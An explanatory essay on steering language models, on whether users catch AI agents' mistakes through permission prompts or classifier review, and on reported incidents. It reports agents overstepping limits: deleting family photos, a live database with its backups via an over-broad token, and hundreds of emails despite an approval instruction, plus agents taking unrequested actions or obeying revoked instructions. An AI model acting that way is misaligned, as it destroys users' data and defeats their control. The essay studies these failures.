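Here v is a list of numbers, as long as h, that points towards some trait, and the number a sets how hard to push in that direction. A negative a pushes away from the trait.

One simple way to find v is to record h for many replies that show the trait and many that show its opposite, average each group, and subtract the second average from the first. Suppose h has two numbers, and they average (1, 3) for cautious replies and (1, −1) for reckless ones. Then v is (0, 4). If h is (2, −1) at some point in a new reply and a is 0.5, the software changes h to (2, 1), which is more like the cautious replies. If a is too large, the text may stop making sense or ignore the question.

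A user can also just write "be cautious" in the prompt, which usually works better than adjusting the model's internals. *AxBench* (Wu et al., 2025) compared these approaches in a set of tests on two of Google's open models. Prompting steered the models better than any method that acted on the internals. Methods based on the internals did best at detecting whether a concept was present in a text, which is useful for informing users rather than for steering the model.

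A later comparison, *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), shows where steering falls short. It tested three small open models on requests at three levels of detail. A request at the broadest level might be to express autonomy. The middle level specified a manner, such as talking about self-directed choices, and the narrowest required exact wording, such as the phrase "self-authored".

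Another language model gave each reply three marks from 0 to 4, for how well it expressed the trait, how well it followed the instruction and how fluent it was. Xu and colleagues combined the marks with a harmonic mean, which falls further than an ordinary average when one mark is low. Marks of 4, 4 and 1 give a score of 3/(1/4 + 1/4 + 1/1) = 2, although their ordinary average is 3. The table gives the scores for personality traits on Gemma-2-9B, one of the three models.

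| Method | Broad trait | Manner | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither prompting nor steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Written instruction with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Direction from subtracting averages | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Direction that the researchers trained | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Steering matched prompting on broad traits, and the trained direction did best on manner. The simple direction was useless for exact wording. Prompting scored about 3.1 across all the tests on this model, compared with 2.56 for the trained direction and 1.98 for the simple direction. The pattern was similar on the other two models. Larger commercial models might respond differently.

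Many of the bookkeeper's instructions are more like requests for exact wording than for a broad trait. For example, "Never pay anything without asking me" forbids one particular action. Pushing the assistant towards caution might make it hesitate over harmless jobs but still make a payment without asking.

Steering would keep working after a compaction had removed a written instruction from the context, because the software adds the direction at every step. These tests didn't measure that advantage. Steering might therefore suit a general preference such as "raise doubts early", but it can't enforce a limit, because it only makes some outputs more likely than others.

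### Sliders for writers

If a written instruction usually works at least as well as a dial, the case for the dial depends on whether people find it easier to use. Users often can't put what they want into words or don't know what they could ask for, a problem called the gulf of envisioning. To narrow this gulf, *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) gives writers sliders for changing the style of a draft.

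To find the sliders for a writing request, DimSteer has the model generate 30 drafts, records the model's internals for each one, and uses a statistical method, principal component analysis, to find up to three directions in which the internals vary most. A second language model compares drafts from the two ends of each direction and names the direction. A request for an urgent message to colleagues about a software crash produced sliders for urgency, formality and directness.

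When the writer moves a slider, the software steers the model in that direction and writes the draft again. It scales the change to the size of h, so a setting of 0.5 adds a change half as large as h. The writer can see sample text for each end of the slider, highlight what changed in the draft, and reset the slider.

Sixteen people revised the same five drafts with the sliders and with ordinary prompts. In the slider condition, the researchers told them to rely on the sliders, although the full product also allows prompts.

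| | Prompts | Sliders |
|---|---|---|
| Typical mental demand, out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Typical frustration, out of 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Average time per task | 5.7 minutes | 3.2 minutes |
| Typical rating of their own success, out of 7 | 6 | 6 |
| People who felt more in control of the text | 7 | 9 |
| People who would rather use it for their own writing | 8 | 8 |

The sliders clearly made revising easier, but it's unclear whether they made people feel more in control. People who preferred prompts liked being able to explain exactly what they wanted, and several others asked for a mixture of sliders and prompts. Nobody independently judged the finished drafts, so the study can't show whether the sliders produced better writing.

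All 16 participants agreed that the sliders offered changes they wanted, but 15 said they wouldn't have thought to ask for those changes in a prompt. One person wanted a description of a storm to feel more uncomfortable but couldn't find the word until they saw a slider labelled "Dissonance".

The labels were only approximate. People generally thought the labels described the changes accurately, but were much less sure that a slider changed only what its label named. Moving a slider towards formality might also make a message longer or colder. Thirteen of the 16 people used the view that highlighted changes. Mallavarapu and Gu consider such checks essential because the directions may mix several properties. In an earlier test of the same method, the two main directions covered only about 44% of the kinds of stylistic change that people asked for.

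The benefits may not depend on reading the internals either. In a small follow-up, eight other people compared DimSteer's labels with labels that a commercial chat model, GPT-5.6 Luna, had suggested for the same requests. They preferred DimSteer's set in 21 of 32 comparisons, and its labels more often named something useful that they hadn't thought of. But they judged about the same share of individual labels useful, 81% for DimSteer and 84% for the chat model. A product that turned the chat model's suggestions into ordinary prompts might do nearly as well, though nobody tried using sliders with those labels.

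### The view or the handle

DimSteer's users saw a word, a slider and the effect on their draft, but not the internals in any meaningful sense. They benefited from having a control for something they wanted to change, and they judged each change by reading the result.

The dashboard gives a stronger reason to examine a chatbot's internals. It showed one man that the chatbot was treating him as a woman. A second language model could have guessed from the conversation that he was a man, but that would not have revealed the chatbot's mistake. Once he saw the mistake, he could have typed "I'm a man" and would probably have got better suggestions without the dashboard's control buttons. Still, five participants said they preferred the buttons to writing prompts, mostly because the buttons saved typing.

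So a view of the internals is most useful to a user when it shows her an assumption that is affecting her results and that she can correct. If it shows nothing she can correct, it may only give her more to read, as the apartment formula did. A control is useful more often, and it need not act on the internals, since prompts and ordinary software settings can make many of the same changes.

Neither study gave people a long job with hidden errors or an agent that could do damage, so the gains were mainly in directing the system and, with the dashboard, in noticing bias. Steering also can't undo past actions, so if the assistant has already written off the old unmatched items, turning a dial towards caution won't restore them.

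For that request, it would have helped the bookkeeper most to see the line "Write off 14 unmatched items as bad debts" before the assistant began, with buttons to approve or change the plan. A probe might one day reveal such an assumption before the assistant acts on it, but the product can already get this line from the list of changes the assistant is about to make. It should use that list rather than the assistant's description of its plan, because the list determines what will happen to the ledger.

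## Whether users notice misbehaviour

The request "Write off 14 unmatched items as bad debts" protects the bookkeeper only if she reads it before she clicks "approve". Coding agents already show users requests like this, sometimes dozens or hundreds a day, so most of the evidence on whether people read them comes from programmers.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the largest test so far. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was changed, so approving it did no harm.

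Only 143 of the testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode, in which a classifier model reviews each action in the user's place and labels it safe or risky. Auto mode blocked 937 of the commands (89.0%).

Early in a session, testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts they refused about 5%, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline fits the research Bainbridge cited on how quickly attention fades when little happens on a display. Part of the decline may instead be because people who click without reading reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

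In everyday use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts, most of which are probably for harmless commands. By the end of a long session, testers refused dangerous commands barely more often than that. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups.

People might still be worth keeping as a second safeguard if they caught what the classifier missed. Anthropic's figures are enough to work out whether they did.

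| | Tester refused | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone. If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers would have refused about 16 of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed. They refused six, so the commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to catch too.

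People might read actions properly if they saw only the few that a classifier was unsure about, but the experiment didn't test that. Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in these sessions, which matters because a classifier that blocked everything would score 100%.

The company published the results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in how they came out. In the blog post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) agreed that the classifier was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but noted that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. Willison would rather find a way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, as the fourth position recommends.

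### Testers and people with their own projects

The testers had no files of their own to lose. They may also have reasoned, correctly, that a command couldn't do much damage in a test environment. Programmers say they are less cautious in such environments. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests and then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 82% were more willing to grant a request in a controlled or isolated environment, and 31% said they were more careful at work than on personal projects. About 77% said they scrutinized requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely.

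If those answers are accurate, people working on their own projects should do better than the testers. But 48% also said they read permission requests carefully, which is hard to reconcile with how often users approve them. A third admitted they had become less careful over time, and Salerno and colleagues suspect the true share is higher.

Higher stakes don't reliably make people more careful. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About a third worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. This group reported approving requests without close review more often than the other developers for six of seven kinds of action.

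Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote were not significantly less likely than other developers to approve its actions without looking closely. Among the careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one kind of action this way, compared with 67% of the others. An agent can delete a database or read a password file without leaving any trace in the code, so reviewing the code won't reveal these actions.

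Developers who knew about the dangers of agents weren't more careful. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who hadn't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Hearing about incidents probably doesn't make people careless, and something the survey didn't measure may explain both the awareness and the lack of review. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that warning users about the risks will make them read approval prompts.

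In a survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four of the riskier kinds of action without scrutiny. This is a correlation, but it fits the evidence that people do better when they have something specific to check.

Anthropic also examined sessions from real projects in May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among sessions in which users approved actions themselves, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. These figures depend on a model's grading of harm. Users also chose their own mode, so the gap may partly reflect differences between the users who chose each one.

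The exact figure of 13.6% probably doesn't apply to people working on their own projects. They have more to lose than the testers, but many of them have also clicked through thousands of prompts. But to match the classifier, they would have to catch dangerous commands more than six times as often as the testers did. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes more sense for people who review a few requests a week than for people who review dozens in an afternoon.

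### Why people reject plans

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them, but only 3% of its requests for permission to take individual actions. One explanation is that people judge better when a question concerns their own goals. For example, a bookkeeper who has no idea what a database command does still knows whether she wants to write off 14 debts.

The two percentages can't establish this, because a rejection rate doesn't measure judgement. If 3% of permission requests and 39% of plans deserved rejection, a user who judged every one correctly would produce these figures, but so would a user who rejected them at random at those rates. Users may also reject plans more often because a plan contains many choices, any of which they might dislike, and because it usually arrives before the work starts, when they are still thinking about the task.

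Users may reject some plans as a way of finding out what they want. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) watched 20 people use an agent to shop, search and book things online. Several hadn't thought to specify a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, until they saw the agent choosing something else. Rejecting a plan for that reason is sensible, but it doesn't mean the user has caught a mistake.

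Researchers need to know in advance which actions people ought to refuse in order to distinguish good judgement from personal preference. Yan (2026) set up such a test in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 American adults who didn't work in software. Participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, of which eleven were necessary for the tasks and seven went beyond what the user had requested. The prompts described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money.

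The 34 people who had to decide on every action blocked about 60% of the unrequested ones and only about 6% of the necessary ones, so they were clearly telling the two apart. But their task was much easier than the testers' because they had 18 prompts and no other work to do, and more than a third of the actions were worth refusing. Yan didn't show anyone the same actions in technical language, so the result can't be attributed entirely to the plain wording.

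Thirty of the 34 participants approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, although the task hadn't called for one. About a third approved buying travel insurance, reading recent bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet, and seven approved a public post saying that the user was travelling. Participants seem to have considered whether an action would help more than whether they had authorised it. They might therefore also approve a harmful action that sounded helpful.

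Another 35 people set rules before the day began. For each of four kinds of consequence, such as spending money or deleting something, they told the assistant to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules. When the assistant asked about actions they hadn't requested, they approved two thirds. After statistical adjustment, this group blocked 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity than those who decided on everything, but felt no less in control. Yan assigned some later recruits only to this group, so the comparison isn't fully randomised.

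Users seem to concentrate on goals. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimated that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% of developers said they stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction, but only 34% said they did when it was about to run a risky command. This difference may only reflect risky commands being rarer than misunderstandings.

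There is reasonable evidence that people can judge actions they understand, but the 39% figure adds little to it. A better test would show half the users an unwanted step, such as the write-off, in a plan, and show the rest the same step in a technical permission prompt.

Even if plans did best in that test, users wouldn't catch every mistake by approving them. The plan "Match each payment to its invoice" is exactly what the bookkeeper wants, but the assistant can still swap the two £480 payments while carrying it out.

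### Work that looks right

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied mistakes of this kind. They gave each of 36 people who knew some Python a coding agent and six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained an error that the supplied automatic checks didn't catch. The instructions warned that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code.

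People fixed the hidden error in 28 of 71 cases. In 65 cases they did something beyond running the compulsory checks, but often it couldn't have revealed the problem. For example, one program that was supposed to total a member's charges ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again or asking the agent to check its own work would not expose this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero.

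The researchers traced how far people got in each case.

| Stage | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some extra checking | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the error | 35 |
| Realised what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the error after this kind of checking | 26 |

Two more people found the error in other ways. The largest drop in numbers was between people who checked something and people who checked the right thing. A bookkeeper could think of the refund test without knowing any Python, because she knows how refunds work.

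People were usually confident in solutions that still contained the error, rating their confidence at four or five out of five in 79% of these cases. A visible failure seemed to make them more alert, but only briefly. They fixed the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but in only one of 11 when one trouble-free task came in between. The second group had only six people, so this comparison needs to be repeated.

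Showing people more of what the agent did may not help either. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three small studies of an agent that browses the web. In the first, 12 people used the agent's existing display, a long list of its steps. When the task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, 10 of 12 attempts ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People found errors faster with it but were not meaningfully more accurate, and when they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. Those who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

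More severe failures may be harder for users to notice. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) asked 73 experienced users about a range of failures. The failures they rated as more severe were also those they considered harder to notice. Users who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than those who hadn't. Experience may have taught them what to look for. But users who can't spot a failure also won't know they have experienced it, which would produce the same pattern.

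### Does experience make people better at it?

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) suggests that experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it run with full automatic approval, but also interrupt it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions use full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, they use it in more than 40%. Experienced users interrupt in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn is the agent's work between the user's message and the point where the agent stops.

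Anthropic sees this as users switching from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. It adds that experienced users may have better instincts for when to intervene. The Decoder, a technology news site, read the same figures as showing that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The rate nearly doubles, but only to 9% of turns.

Some of the increase must come from the change of method. A new user who doesn't like a command can refuse it at the prompt, while someone who has turned the prompts off has to interrupt. A little arithmetic shows how much this could explain. Suppose that experience changed only the share of sessions with automatic approval, from 20% to 40%, and that all sessions had equally many turns. To raise interruptions from 5% to 9%, people would have to interrupt 21% of turns with automatic approval and 1% without it:

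0.2 × 21 + 0.8 × 1 = 5

0.4 × 21 + 0.6 × 1 = 9

A gap that wide is possible but seems unlikely, so something else probably contributes, though not necessarily skill. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input, and people who stay for 750 sessions may have been different from the start.

Users' reasons for interrupting an agent don't establish whether they notice misbehaviour. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%), and in 7% of cases the user had enough help to carry on alone. Nobody checked how many interruptions prevented a mistake, or how many mistakes passed without an interruption. Fewer interruptions can also mean there is less to correct. Among Anthropic's staff, human interventions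 fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled.

A better test of skill is whether people catch errors that researchers have planted. In the programming study by Dissanayake and colleagues, experience with AI agents made no detectable difference to this, but programming skill did. Beginners fixed 17% of the planted errors, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers.

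Anthropic's analysis of expertise supports the same conclusion. Among Claude Code sessions that ran into trouble, those whose users seemed expert at the task reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 4% for apparent novices. However, a model judged expertise from the transcript, partly by whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so the way expertise was measured may explain some of the link. Even so, years of bookkeeping would probably help a bookkeeper catch errors more than a year of using the assistant would.

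### When people step in

In logs of coding sessions, people objected far more often after an agent had finished a turn than while it was working. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to make their logs public. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5% of turns. After about 46% of turns, their next message corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure. Half of all turns lasted about 20 seconds or less, which leaves little time to interrupt. These developers were early adopters, so the rates may differ elsewhere, and language models labelled the messages, which may have introduced errors.

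Users can't count on the agent to raise doubts for them. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in only about 3% of these turns. Anthropic's February study had found that Claude Code asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, especially on complex tasks. The difference surprised Baumann and colleagues. The two studies covered different users and periods.

Frequent objections also don't mean that users are catching the serious problems. In 41% of the sessions, the agent wrote more than 99% of the code that the developer kept, and users objected about as often as in other sessions. Yet an automatic scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines of this code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of the code themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, but a likely reason is that a program with a security hole can still run normally,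 so users see nothing to object to.

People can watch a web agent as it clicks through pages. Guo and colleagues recorded 400 tasks, half standard and half chosen by the 20 participants. People stepped in for three main reasons: the agent had made a mistake or was repeating the same steps, it was ignoring a preference, or it couldn't get past a page, for instance because of a captcha. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo.

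They also differed a good deal in how they did it. The researchers sorted them into four groups:

- **Hands-off** users almost never intervened.
- **Takeover** users stepped in rarely and late, then tended to finish the job themselves.
- **Hands-on** users intervened often and passed control back and forth.
- **Collaborative** users made short, early corrections and then handed the task back.

The researchers had set the number of groups at four, and 20 people are too few to show that users naturally fall into these types. But the same permission settings would clearly protect a hands-off user much less than a hands-on one.

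Ideally, an agent would pause just when its user was about to object. Guo and colleagues trained models to predict when users would intervene, and the best one was correct on 85% of steps. A model that always predicted "no intervention" would have scored the same, because people left most steps alone. The trained model did identify some of the interventions, and 16 people who tried an agent with this ability rated it more useful than earlier participants had rated the original. But the model was still far too unreliable for users to depend on it to decide when they could stop watching.

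Programmers can object late because they can still discard the code an agent has written. Only 59% of the code that agents produced in the SWE-chat sessions ended up in the versions developers saved, and much of the rest was code they had looked at and thrown away. The bookkeeper can also discard a draft reconciliation, but can't take back a reminder that the assistant has already emailed to a customer.

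## Whether users can stop the system and undo what it did

If the assistant is emailing reminders to customers who have already paid, the bookkeeper may still be able to stop it before it sends the rest. Most of the evidence on whether users manage to stop a system in time comes from accidents, and several of the people in charge were technically skilled.

### 695 reported incidents

The incident study by Wang and colleagues, which includes the Replit and Amazon cases, began with 3,754 records in two public collections, the AIAAIC repository and the AI Incident Database. The researchers searched for the names of 98 agent products, records tagged "agentic", and titles containing "agent" or "bot". After removing duplicates, they had 950 candidates. They checked each against its news reports and dropped 255, most often because the system wasn't an agent.

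Two of the researchers identified the kinds of failure by describing what had gone wrong in 200 of the incidents, grouping similar descriptions, and revising the groups over more than 16 rounds. One incident can show several kinds of failure. The two researchers also recorded the agent's level of autonomy, which is low when the user takes part in each step and high when the agent acts alone between the points where it involves the user.

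| Kind of failure | Incidents | Low autonomy | High autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| People don't know they are dealing with an AI, or what role it has | 88 | 63 | 25 |
| People can't tell where information came from or whether anyone checked it | 224 | 184 | 40 |
| Users can't see what the agent is doing, has done or will do next | 38 | 19 | 19 |
| Users can't easily pause, redirect or restrict the agent | 81 | 45 | 36 |
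| The agent does more than the user asked | 261 | 170 | 91 |
| Nobody notices an error before it has consequences | 152 | 114 | 38 |
| A failure is visible, but there is no time to stop it | 60 | 6 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent, or to hand over to a person, fails | 42 | 25 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly correct the damage | 42 | 22 | 20 |
| The agent's behaviour drifts over repeated use | 56 | 43 | 13 |
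| Permission given for one purpose spreads to others | 44 | 16 | 28 |
| Users come to depend on the agent in an unhealthy way | 54 | 49 | 5 |

These counts of reported cases can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many times people used agents without trouble. Severe accidents are also more likely to make the news, while those that companies kept quiet or nobody noticed go unreported. When the researchers checked 280 records their search had passed over, they found 23 that belonged in the study. That suggests they missed about 230 altogether, although all 23 fitted the existing 12 kinds.

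The most lopsided row counts incidents in which users had no time to stop a visible failure. This happened in 54 of the 242 high-autonomy incidents (22%), but in only 6 of the 453 low-autonomy ones (1%). Part of this difference follows from what low autonomy means. A chatbot's bad advice usually does no damage until somebody acts on it, so that person has a chance to reconsider. The high-autonomy incidents are also mostly recent, so the comparison is partly between older and newer products.

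To step in successfully, a user needs a visible sign that something is wrong, enough time to react, and a way to stop whatever is causing the damage. To undo the damage, she also needs something to restore from.

### A visible sign

In early 2026 Nick Davidov, the founder of a venture capital firm, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, to tidy his wife's desktop. According to Docker, which sells software for isolating programs, he gave it permission to delete only temporary Office files. It deleted a folder with about 15 years of family photos, which Docker says held at least 15,000 files. He couldn't see which files Cowork was removing until the folder was gone, so a stop button wouldn't have saved the photos because he had no reason to press it sooner.

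Users sometimes discover that an agent is deleting the wrong files only when it fails to delete some of them. In *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user describes asking Codex to remove unnecessary files from a project folder. Codex started deleting files across the whole drive. The user noticed only when error messages appeared about files Codex didn't have permission to delete, and lost about 700 GB.

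Users can't stop even a slow failure in time if nothing shows them it is happening. In *Claude deleted my one week work!*, a post on a Google forum, Saw_Moe quoted an agent's message that its delete command had been running for more than 16 minutes and had removed an app's entire source code. Nobody has confirmed either forum report, but in both accounts the user could have pressed a stop button much earlier if the screen had shown what was happening.

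These users would have gained little from knowing how language models work and more from seeing a running count of deleted files. If the bookkeeper expects three overdue notices to go out and sees "12 notices sent", she knows at once that something is wrong.

### Enough time

An AI agent took about nine seconds to delete the main database that customers of PocketOS, a software company, relied on, along with the backups stored with it. The agent, running in the AI code editor Cursor, was doing a routine job in the company's test environment when it found an access token, which works like a password for programs. Somebody had issued the token for managing web domains, but it also allowed its holder to delete live data, and the agent used it to do so.

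In September 2026 a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The developer later removed the post, which TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* describes. The average rate was 468 files a second. How many files a user loses before stopping such a process depends on three delays:

files lost = files deleted per second × (seconds to notice + seconds to react + seconds for the stop to work)

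Even if the developer had noticed at once and the stop had worked instantly, the agent would have deleted about 4,700 files if they took ten seconds to react, and 234 if they took half a second. Knowing more might help a user notice or react sooner, but nobody can react fast enough to prevent large losses at that speed. Slowing the agent down works much better. If the software allowed one deletion a second, the agent would delete ten files in the ten seconds a user took to react.

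Companies with security staff aren't fast enough either. Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* reports a survey in which 32.2% of respondents said they could detect and contain an unauthorised action within minutes using automated tools. Another 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Both groups would have been too late to stop the deletion at PocketOS. The company needed a delay before the deletion took effect, like the two-day hold on payments to changed bank details.

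### A stop that reaches the process

Summer Yue noticed OpenClaw deleting emails from her inbox while most of them were still there, so she had some time to act, but she could not stop it from her phone. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

Typing "stop" sends a message to the model. It can work only if the software passes the message on promptly and the model then produces an output that halts the job. Ending the program doesn't depend on the model. A user who doesn't know this difference may lose time repeating the message instead of ending the program.

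People in other incidents also had to go outside the product to regain control. When a German man's Alexa started playing loud music at 2 a.m. while he was out, he couldn't stop it from his phone, and it played until police entered the flat and unplugged it. At an Australian telecoms company, an automated system kept sending technicians to jobs by mistake while staff tried to stop it. Stopping the system couldn't recover the cost of technicians already on the road.

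Stopping the agent may not be enough, because a command it has started can keep running separately. The CyberSec Guru's blog post *Anatomy of a Catastrophe* reports that this happened in July 2026 at the Mythic Society, a heritage organisation in Bengaluru. The director of its project to record ancient inscriptions had asked Claude Code to clear an application's cache. The agent wrote a delete command with a placeholder for the folder's name, but the placeholder came out blank, so the command applied to everything instead of just that folder's contents.

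The agent detected the problem and tried to end the command, but a safety classifier blocked both attempts, apparently because it classified them as interference with the user's work. The deletion ran for four minutes, until the director manually shut down the whole Linux environment. The same safety system had allowed the original command. A classifier that reviews each action can therefore interfere with stopping a command, and developers should test for this separately from how many dangerous commands it blocks.

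### Something to restore from

Stopping an agent does not undo the damage it has already done, even when the stop works perfectly. Whether the user can repair that damage depends on what backups or other means of recovery existed beforehand and whether the agent could reach them.

PocketOS had backups, but the same token could delete them. The developer who lost 48,218 files had a Git repository, which stores a project's earlier versions. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* explains that the agent was rebuilding a test environment that contained junctions, a type of link to folders elsewhere on the computer. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders and deleted the files they linked to. It also damaged the repository so badly that the earlier versions could not be recovered. Other developers criticised the lack of a copy on another machine.

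The recycle bin gives similarly weak protection, because some commands bypass it. Google's Antigravity agent ran such a command while clearing a single project's cache and erased a user's entire D: drive. Recovery software mostly failed. At the Mythic Society, it found the names of the missing files, but their contents were blank because the drive had already cleared the space. The society lost about 15% of its records, including the only photographs of some heritage sites.

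Users can't undo some effects of a system's actions, however careful they are. An agent exploring a gym's booking system removed another member from a waiting list. When asked to undo this, it reported that it couldn't restore the person's place. That member had never used the agent and had no way to stop it.

Wang and colleagues conclude that an undo feature can't simply be added to the interface afterwards, because it works only if the original action preserves whatever is needed to reverse it. So the morning's backup of the accounts protects the bookkeeper only if the assistant can't access it.

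### What the people in charge knew

The accidents can be sorted by what somebody would have had to know to prevent them.

| Incident | Useful knowledge | What the person in charge knew or did |
|---|---|---|
| Family photos | Whether the product enforced his limit on what to delete | Davidov had set a limit, but the agent could still delete other files |
| PocketOS database | What the access token allowed | Somebody had issued it for domains, and nobody seems to have realised it could delete live data |
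| Yue's inbox | That a long conversation can lose an instruction, and that a typed stop may not work | Yue directs AI alignment at Meta, and had tested the instruction on a small inbox |
| 48,218 files | That deleting through a link can destroy the original, and that a local history is no backup | A developer, apparently with no copy elsewhere |
| Mythic Society | How a blank name changes a delete command, and which drives the command could reach | A former IT professional, who had delegated the job of writing the command |

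Yue's case is the only one in which knowing how a language model's context works would have helped. She very probably knew a great deal about language models already, but she seems not to have known how one product behaved with a large inbox. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) quotes her as calling it a "rookie mistake".

The agent's own account is weak evidence of what went wrong. When Yue asked whether it remembered being told not to act without approval, it replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. But her question had restated the instruction, so the reply doesn't show that the agent still had access to it when it started deleting.

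In the other four cases, the missing facts were about tokens, links, commands and backups, and general expertise in computing didn't reliably supply them. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that a developer accidentally lost files even while working on safeguards against deletion.

The incidents show that expertise isn't a sufficient safeguard, especially when overlooking a single fact about one system can cause an accident despite everything else the expert knows. They don't show that expertise is useless, because experts who prevent an accident rarely make the news, and experts are more likely than other people to give an agent access to databases and whole drives.

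### Typed and enforced limits

Davidov, Yue and the founder whose database Replit's agent deleted had all set limits of some kind, but the agents were still technically able to do what those limits ruled out.

As with the bookkeeper's rule against unapproved payments, a typed prohibition only makes an action less likely. Wang and colleagues describe such a prohibition as a request that the agent weighs against others, not a boundary it can't cross. Users can rule the action out by withholding the permission it requires.

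Typed limits are still worth writing. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026) gave Claude Code the same harmless tasks with and without a statement of what it was authorised to do. The agent took unrequested actions, such as deleting unrelated files, in 17.1% of the scenarios without the statement and in none with it. They think the agent was responding to the statement itself and wasn't working out the limits from the task. If so, the limits the bookkeeper remembers to write protect her well, but she has much less protection where she leaves a limit out because she assumes any clerk would know it.

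A typed limit may also be weaker when something else in the context contradicts it. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory still contained withdrawn instructions. The agents took the unsafe action in 12.9% of trials even when the prompt explicitly prohibited it. Most of these cases came from one scenario about deleting backups, in which the prohibition allowed an exception with written approval and the withdrawn instruction included a statement that it took priority. In the other four scenarios with a prohibition, the rate was 4.6%.

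A small risk adds up when an agent is repeatedly in situations that could lead it to break a rule. If a typed rule fails 4.6% of the time and each occasion is independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 occasions is 1 − 0.954²⁰, or about 61%. That may be tolerable for a rule about spreadsheet layout, but not for one about payments.

Enforced limits fail for different reasons, such as allowing too much access. The PocketOS token's limit was far wider than its purpose required. In the survey that Infosecurity Magazine reports, 94% of respondents were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, yet only 32.7% gave agents the minimum. With an enforced limit, users don't have to predict what the model will do, but someone still has to find out what the permission covers. An "ask me first" setting isn't a firm limit, since it leaves the decision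 to whoever answers the prompt. Yan concludes that setting rules in advance helps only when the rules settle a decision.

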